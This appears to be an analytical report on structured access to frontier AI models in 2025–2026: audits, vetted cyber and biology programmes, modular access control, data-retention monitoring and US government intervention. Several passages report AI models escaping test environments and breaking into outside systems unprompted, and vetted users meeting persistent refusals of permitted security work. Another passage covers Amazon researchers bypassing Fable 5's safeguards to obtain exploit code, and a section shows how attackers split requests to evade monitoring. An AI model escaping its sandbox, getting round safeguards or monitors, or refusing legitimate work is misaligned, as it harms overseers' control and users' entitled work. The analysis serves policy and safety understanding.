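Text-only tests have two other weaknesses. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor also can't separate the model from the filters around it, and so may mistake a filter's effect for the model's own behavior. That would matter if somebody stole the weights, since the thief would get the model without the filters.

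Casper and colleagues want auditors to have documents as well, including details of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can test other things instead.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to text-only audits. It calls black-box access the necessary minimum and notes that such access carries fewer risks than deeper access. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model and measure how the system behaves. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the paper sets only a minimum and leaves open when auditors need more.

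Developers have several reasons for refusing auditors more access. Auditors might leak trade secrets, or weights that other people could misuse. They might also find poor performance or careless management, which could damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. The public shares the worry about leaks, but the possibility of damaging findings is a reason to have the audit. Google also lobbied the European Union on access in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

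Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of leaks. An auditor could write tests using a mock version of the model, which the developer could then run on the real one. For unrestricted access, the auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could make auditors liable for leaks, as in financial auditing. Deciding what to reveal still requires care, because revealing a few weights may be harmless, while some combinations of other values would let a person reconstruct part of the model. They therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

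"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" makes a persuasive case for deeper access, but the case rests mainly on what the methods can do in research. The paper does not compare text-only and full-access audits of the same commercial model, so we don't know how many serious faults a text-only audit would miss. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Bucknall is an author of both this paper and the one on researchers' needs, so the two papers are not fully independent.

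Regulators have been slow to say how much access is enough. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act did not spell out minimum conditions for outside research, and that British and American proposals were not binding. The EU's later Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) breaks this down into access to the model, information about it, and time for the evaluation. All three matter, since an auditor who has only a weekend to study a model's activations won't learn much from them.

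### Awards and actual use

Research programmes had become much larger by 2026, but many of them supported research that uses AI models rather than research on the models. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers gives people at selected institutions free use of the company's most advanced models for tasks such as testing hypotheses or preparing grant applications. OpenAI started with 10,000 researchers in the summer of 2026 and planned to reach 100,000 through 2027. Although a biologist may find this access very useful, it does not help someone who wants to examine the model itself.

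OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which reopened in February 2025 after a pause, supports people who study AI's risks and effects on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants can get up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, for any publicly available model. OpenAI particularly encourages early-stage researchers and those with little money to apply. Meta favoured applicants with earlier publications when it shared OPT-175B, but it was giving them the weights, whereas OpenAI risks only $1,000 and can close the account. The credits help with the costs that Bucknall and Trager's interviewees mentioned, but they don't give researchers deeper access than other customers have.

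Even a generous award may go unused. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined what ten programmes for academic and non-profit researchers said publicly on 19 September 2026. Six came from AI companies, including one for life scientists that checks who they are. The others came from a public agency, two universities and a group of institutions. Two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents produced these counts:

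| What the public documents said | Programmes out of 10 |
|---|---:|
| Stated at least one condition for eligibility | 9 |
| Did not say how long access lasts | 6 |
| Reported no measure of use or results | 7 |
| Did not show a clear path from award to intended use without the institution's help | 8 or 9 |

Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for admission, but both readings turned up only three. The programmes were fairly clear about who could apply but much less clear about what happened afterwards.

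The study examined documents, so it cannot show how many researchers received an award and never used it. The last count in the table is the least certain because it includes unclear cases and the two readings often produced different results for individual programmes.

Lavinda used her own award, a workspace for 25 people at an American university, to show how an award can stall. The university required staff to contact its technology department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public scientific information, and received an automatic ticket. Eighteen days later, she had received no decision and no request for further documents. The company could count the workspace as awarded while her students were still waiting for permission to use it.

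One case can't show how common such delays are, and the university may have been considering the request internally. Lavinda suggests that programmes report how many awards lead to substantive use and how long this takes. Companies that host the models could easily record at least the first login.

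## Vetted access to cyber and biology models, 2025–2026

In 2025 AI companies began to check some customers' identities again, about three years after OpenAI had stopped reviewing its customers' products. In April OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government-issued identity document to use some of its most advanced models through the API. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that blocked help with biological weapons, and it allowed exemptions for vetted customers whose legitimate research the classifiers would hinder. By late 2026 both companies had programmes that gave approved security specialists and biologists help that their models refused to others.

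The cyber programmes are larger than the biology ones. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make software do what its owner doesn't want. Both may write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw. Defenders do this to prove the flaw is serious or to check that a repair works. A filter that checks only the request is unlikely to distinguish defenders from attackers, so the model's developer has to find out who is asking.

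### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By May it had three levels, described in VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster*. GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards was for general work. Verified defenders could use the same model for tasks such as analysing malicious software. A few approved teams also got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The full version followed in June, only for verified defenders, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

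In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen requests about cybersecurity. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company reported how often each model went along with a set of advanced requests, such as developing an exploit:

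| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to refuse such requests. Daybreak Blue may still be useful for reviewing code, investigating incidents and similar work, which OpenAI recommends it for and the test did not cover. But a defender who passed the identity check would still get refusals if her work involved exploits. OpenAI wrote the test itself, and the figures measure how often a model responded, not how good its answers were.

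On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported that only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first, and that the rest would follow over the coming weeks. The same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages, but it now gives successively larger groups access to a model on its own servers and can stop or reverse the process if something goes wrong.

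### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic started with a much shorter list of users. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It had no plans to make the model generally available. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model.

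On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on them could do, and they also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

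About 200 organisations now had the model, well under 1 per cent of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need such tools. Anthropic could not choose the rest one by one, and it said that no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

Anthropic first widened access by restricting what the model would do. In June it released Fable 5, which gave the public a model of the Mythos class but blocked cyber work that could serve attackers as well as defenders. Its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, stayed with approved users. (A US government directive interrupted access to both from 12 June.)

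In August Anthropic tried restricting the model's output. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, but they could not talk to the model and received only a list of flaws, with a severity rating and a suggested repair for each. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users can receive only specific outputs such as a patch. OpenAI had favoured constrained applications of GPT-3 for the same reason. The protection is good but incomplete, since a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software would interest an attacker as much as the software's owner.

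Finally, on 6 October, Anthropic opened applications for three tiers of direct access, which include both its Mythos models and less restricted versions of its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood on 2 December, sets out the differences:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing and developing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
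| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant. In every tier, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent.

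Google also began cautiously with its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, restricting initial access when it announced the model on 30 September.

### An applicant at the gates

Consider a small company that does penetration tests for banks and hospitals and wants Red Team Access to Claude. It has no formal accreditation. It would have to get through six checks:

1. *Identity.* An administrator applies from the account that the company will use. She needs a government-issued photo ID, not a photocopy, and Anthropic may ask her to take a live selfie.
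2. *Organisation.* She gives the company's legal name, address and registration number. Because the company is unaccredited, it must have been registered for at least a year.
3. *Purpose.* She describes the work and backs this up with public information about the company's services, at least two testers with recognised qualifications, and a client reference or redacted report from the past 12 months.
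4. *Tier.* Anthropic decides whether the work justifies Red Team Access. If the company qualifies only for Defense Access, it gets that while the review continues.
5. *Network and devices.* The company attests that it controls its testers' devices, limits their outbound connections, uses logins that resist phishing and has done background checks.
6. *Logging.* It accepts that Anthropic will retain its data to monitor for misuse.

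OpenAI has similar checks, and for high-risk tools in Daybreak Red it also only allows connections from an approved list of network addresses, as Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports. A stolen password is of little use to a thief who can't connect from one of those addresses. Since September, OpenAI has also required individuals in Daybreak to log in with a hardware security key, a small device the user must have at hand. Jason Rohrer got into the GPT-3 beta with a login somebody sent him, which a hardware key would have made much harder.

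Even after passing all six checks, our applicant can use Red Team Access only on its own code and systems. Because its business is testing other people's, it needs a second approval for each service it sells, which takes about a week. Even then, only its own staff may use the model, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts. Like OpenAI's rule on companies that pass on access to its models, these limits help prevent unvetted customers from using a model through an approved company.

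These checks require much better evidence than the GPT-3 waiting list did, because a certificate that Anthropic can look up in a public register is harder to fake than a plausible description. But Anthropic takes applicants' word for several security controls, and a real employee of a real company can still misuse a model.

The checks also favour people with credentials, as Meta's did when it shared OPT-175B. An independent researcher can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled. In its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood in October, Anthropic listed other reasons for turning organisations away. It is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over its access.

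Admission can take less than a day. The blog AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked its author's security work one morning in spring and that Anthropic approved the author that afternoon. The earlier version of the programme, in force at the time, had a single level and covered weaker models. In December, however, Anthropic warned that Red Team reviews were taking longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand.

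### GPT-Rosalind-6 and its refusals

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its biology model for vetted users, in April 2026, with customers including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. A new version, GPT-Rosalind-6, followed on 30 October. The Argentine news site Infobae (2026), citing OpenAI's technical documentation, reports that the new version has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

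OpenAI tested both models on a set of questions about biological risk developed with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. When refusals did not count as correct, Astra answered 63.3 per cent correctly and GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3 per cent correctly. The two models have identical weights, so the most likely explanation is that Astra could have answered many of the questions it refused.

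It is less obvious why the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8 per cent. Approved biologists who switch to the new model will get about five times as many refusals on questions like these. OpenAI may have become more careful because the new model is more capable. Its first-attempt success rate on a genomics test was 37.7 per cent, up from 16.7 per cent. Both versions were supposed to refuse help with making biological weapons, but we can't tell from a refusal rate alone whether a model refused the right questions.

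An organisation that wants GPT-Rosalind-6 must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and proper control over who can use it. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's results before they use them for an experiment or a publication. This review should catch mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a reviewer who intends to misuse the results.

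According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Anthropic runs a comparable Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cyber work does not carry over to biology, so a penetration tester with Red Team Access is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards.

### Three ways to serve different users

Developers have two established ways to give vetted users more than the public gets, and researchers are testing a third.

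The first is to train a separate version. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol with further training that reduced refusals and improved certain skills. The extra training can also make a model worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber did better than GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even those Astra attempted without refusing. So vetted users of GPT-6 Cyber get new abilities as well as fewer refusals, and OpenAI has a more dangerous set of weights to protect.

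The second way is to run one model with different safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6 is an example, and Liu describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 except for its more permissive safeguards. This is cheaper, and the developer can change what each version allows without retraining the model. But the public version has all the abilities of the restricted one, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can use them. Anthropic therefore relies much more on good classifiers than Google did with its gallery of celebrities, which did not contain private people.

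Developers can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic routes some legitimate security work away from Fable 5 to another model, presumably a weaker one, since Fable 5 was its most capable model for the general public. A defender who triggers the classifier by mistake still gets an answer from the other model. Latitude used much the same approach with AI Dungeon in 2021.

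The third way would put different abilities in different parts of the model. In a conventional model, knowledge of viruses is spread through the same weights as everything else, so a developer can't simply switch it off. The developer could leave virology out of the training data, but would then need to train another model for virologists. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that needs only one training run.

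They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for every sensitive subject, alongside a large core that is always on. With modules for virology and cybersecurity, a layer would compute

output = core(x) + a · virology(x) + b · cyber(x)

where x is the layer's input and a and b are switches, each either 1 or 0. A virologist would get a = 1 and b = 0, and the general public would get 0 for both.

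The switches are useful only if each module holds the knowledge for its own subject, and the training procedure is designed to achieve this. When the model trains on a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both process the text. The module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment. Most of the knowledge specific to virology should therefore end up in the module. On ordinary text the core always learns, and one randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on too, so that the core works well with or without it.

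Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM performed about as well as the more expensive approach of training five separate models on filtered data. Each subject can also be turned on or off separately, which allows 16 combinations, whereas filtering would need a new training run for each.

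They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that tries to make a trained model forget. GRAM also kept much more of the sensitive material out of the core in an experiment where half the labels were missing. This could matter in practice, since nobody can label every sensitive page on the internet.

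The researchers measured how well a model predicts text about a subject, not what it can do. A score of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training. In an early test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on a removed topic and 0.99 on one it kept, while filtering scored 0.65 and 0.99. The score on a removed subject doesn't fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps to predict any text. We can't tell from such a score whether somebody could still get dangerous help from the model.

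Roland and colleagues have tried the method only on models with up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than those in the vetted programmes. In their tests, which started at 50 million parameters, switching off a subject removed more of it in larger models, which is encouraging. But they trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and one result at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Some subjects may overlap too much to separate. For example, it may not be possible to build a model that is excellent at finding and repairing flaws but can't write exploits, which is what many defenders' suppliers would like to offer the public.

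### Zero data retention and monitoring

Many business customers use AI models under zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers. A hospital or bank may need this to meet its own obligations. The provider can still check each request automatically as it arrives, but it has no record to review later.

This became a bigger problem as models grew more capable, because an attacker can divide a project into steps that each look harmless. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Many people have good reasons to ask either question, so monitoring can flag a possible attack only if it covers both conversations and links them to the same user.

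Anthropic required business customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let it retain their data for 30 days. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic believed monitoring was necessary, since the rule gave its competitors a selling point.

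On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's text stays either on the customer's own computers or on OpenAI's in encrypted form, with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it seems, but its staff can't read the text. The customer may choose to share the text when appealing a decision.

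This would avoid the kind of leak that exposed AI Dungeon players' stories, because no moderator or labelling contractor at the provider would see the text. But OpenAI could not check the software's flags, and most flags can be false when abuse is rare. If an employee is misusing a company's account, the company can investigate and will usually want to. If the company itself is the attacker, OpenAI has only a category and a severity rating to use in deciding whether to close the account.

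According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI also kept an exception to zero retention for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Ordinary ChatGPT accounts never had zero retention.

Anthropic soon moved in the same direction by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. It exempted some customers from retention until the system was ready. Its Cyber Verification Program still requires retention by default, along with human review of automated flags. Because Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support that review, Anthropic's customers there can join the programme only if they have an exemption. The odd result is that organisations whose data Anthropic can't inspect may join, while those willing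 to let it read their flagged requests have to wait.

### What the vetted users found

By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic had earlier used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers have fixed both.

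OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and 588 of these vulnerabilities were new. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), TechCrunch reported that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, which is less than $1,300 per vulnerability.

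Finding a software flaw doesn't protect users until someone repairs it, and a list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing vulnerabilities had become the bottleneck. Reports differ on how many of the GPT-6 Cyber findings had been repaired. The Vanguard USA, relaying CyberScoop, wrote that the owners had patched all the vulnerabilities. CNA reported only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed patches. CNA's account is more plausible because there were so many vulnerabilities and volunteers maintain much open-source software.

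These results are good evidence that the models are useful to defenders, but weaker evidence for vetting. OpenAI's own staff, who needed no access programme, made the Firefox and Linux discoveries. Some defensive work also doesn't need a restricted model. Customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, CyberScoop reported. At the time it still ran on Opus 4.8, which anyone could use. The 10,000 flaws are the best evidence for Glasswing, because outside organisations found them with a model the public did not have. It is unknown whether restricting the model also prevented attacks.

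### Refusals inside the programmes

Defenders have complained mostly about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Security researchers told OpenAI that they had met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialists. Approved users of Claude may also find some permitted work blocked, and Anthropic says it is still reducing such errors.

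Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is reasonable because attackers need no approval and open models lag the best closed ones by only months. OpenAI's own test supports it for work involving exploits, since Daybreak Blue completed only 2 per cent of those requests. A refusal hinders approved defenders less than it used to, though, because they can apply for Daybreak Red. The limits most affect people who do serious security work but can't prove it to a company's satisfaction.

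Customers also worried about what would happen to their data. A penetration tester's requests may describe an unrepaired weakness in a client's network, so the logs that help a provider catch attackers would be very useful to anyone who stole them. OpenAI told customers that they could continue to opt out of having their Daybreak data used to train its models, but this doesn't address the concerns of customers who object to any record being kept.

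Access also affects competition between security companies, since one that gets a model early can find flaws that its rivals miss. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers" for this reason. Small businesses can still benefit from Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5 without joining a programme by using products that the two companies' partners build on these restricted models, but they then depend on a security company that has access.

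Vetting has a more basic limit that did not exist with GPT-3, which is that checking a customer's identity does not prevent a model from attacking something the customer never asked it to. The cyber models can do this because they work as agents, which take many steps on their own. Over the summer, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and broke into outside systems without any customer telling them to.

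OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that its user sets. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model works on a task while it can reach a vulnerable service that is not part of the task. GPT-5.6-Cyber left this service alone in 94.49 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 99.93 per cent, which reduces the failures from about 55 in every 1,000 runs to fewer than one. With the safety instructions that OpenAI recommends for real use, GPT-6 Cyber had no failures. A model may behave differently on a real network, where nobody has marked which machines are out of bounds. OpenAI still advises its approved customers to run the model in an isolated environment and to have a person supervise high-risk work.

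## Who decides on access: companies and the US government, 2026

Until 2026, the company that built a model nearly always decided who could use it. That June, the US government intervened in the release of the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Fable 5, Anthropic's main public model, was unavailable to everyone for 19 days. The episode tests the usual answers to the old objection that structured access gives a few companies too much power.

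### The objection and two replies

Shevlane acknowledges in *Structured access* that developers may make poor decisions about who gets which capabilities, especially because they profit from selling access, and that the people affected may have no way to hold them to account. When OpenAI set conditions for Project December, for example, Jason Rohrer had to accept them or lose access to GPT-3, and no outside body had a say.

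Shevlane's first reply is that governments can make rules for developers. A shop decides whom to serve, but the law forbids it from selling alcohol to children. A government could likewise set standards for which capabilities developers offer, in what form and to whom, and could require them to give outside researchers a minimum of access. An independent civil society body could also set these standards. He also imagines a "GitHub for structured access", a central service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use each one.

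The second reply is that publishing a model's weights gives everyone, in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, a freedom to use the model but no power over how others use it. A woman could download Stable Diffusion to illustrate her poems, but she couldn't stop a stranger from using it to make sexual images of her. Shevlane also doubts that less powerful people gain most from open release. Making handcuffs more widely available mainly helps the police, who have the legal right to arrest people, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor her boss.

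### A voluntary review, then a ban

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

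According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the 30 days replaced an earlier plan for 90. Taking part might prove close to mandatory in practice, according to the same analysis, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory export control directive. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

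Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. 9to5Mac reported that customers' Fable 5 sessions ended with an error. Software that called the model through the API also got errors until its developers switched it to another model.

### The evidence behind the directive

According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

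Officials had a more general reason to worry, because Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks thought there was some truth in this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a bypass that worked for all kinds of requests could have given the public abilities that Anthropic reserved for a short list of organisations.

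The Amazon researchers do not seem to have found such a bypass. Anthropic repeated their tests on eight other models, and all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, but an outside expert reached a similar conclusion. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer and now chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also present.

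Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed there was "any factual basis for this action". He added that it was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" for an administration that wanted to beat China (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). He can't speak for a whole industry, but his technical point agrees with Anthropic's tests. Officials could have answered it by publishing their own assessment with the details of the attack removed.

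The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. The dispute makes it harder to rule out political motives, though officials soon asked OpenAI to limit a release as well.

### About 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, but only to about 20 customers, which it did not name.

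| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A few trusted partners | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | No customers | Some US organisations | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | Public | Some US organisations | About 20 customers |

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. The government could examine the short list of organisations with access to Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was open to the public, so its safety depended on safeguards that officials doubted.

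Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a limited preview at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. A company keeps the decision if it only reports its list, but not if it must wait for approval. Quartz (2026) also described a government-curated list and noted that this went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

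OpenAI said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and others who need them. It complied because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. OpenAI was already vetting customers for its own cyber models, so it is unlikely to have objected to selective access itself. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-author of a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, objected to how the government was choosing customers. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

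The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

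Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That wording sounds much more like licensing than voluntary review. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. A classifier treats a request the same way regardless of the user's nationality. Officials may have chosen export controls mainly because they already had the power to impose them.

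OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated it.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the administration to publish it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had read the framework by then, while officials had largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can plan a release around them, which gives it an advantage over a rival that has to guess.

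*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing on 13 October, when the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, which Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord covers how companies monitor their models and includes little about who may use them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum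 internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

The government has also kept a direct role in some admissions, through its joint reviews of applicants for Anthropic's most restricted cyber tier.

Shevlane's first reply requires public rules, but in 2026 public officials mostly made decisions without them. Only a small group of developers had read the framework, so others could not look up whether their next model needed a review. It is reasonable to keep the officials' hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests. But this does not justify hiding which kinds of model need a review, how long a review takes, or how a company can appeal.

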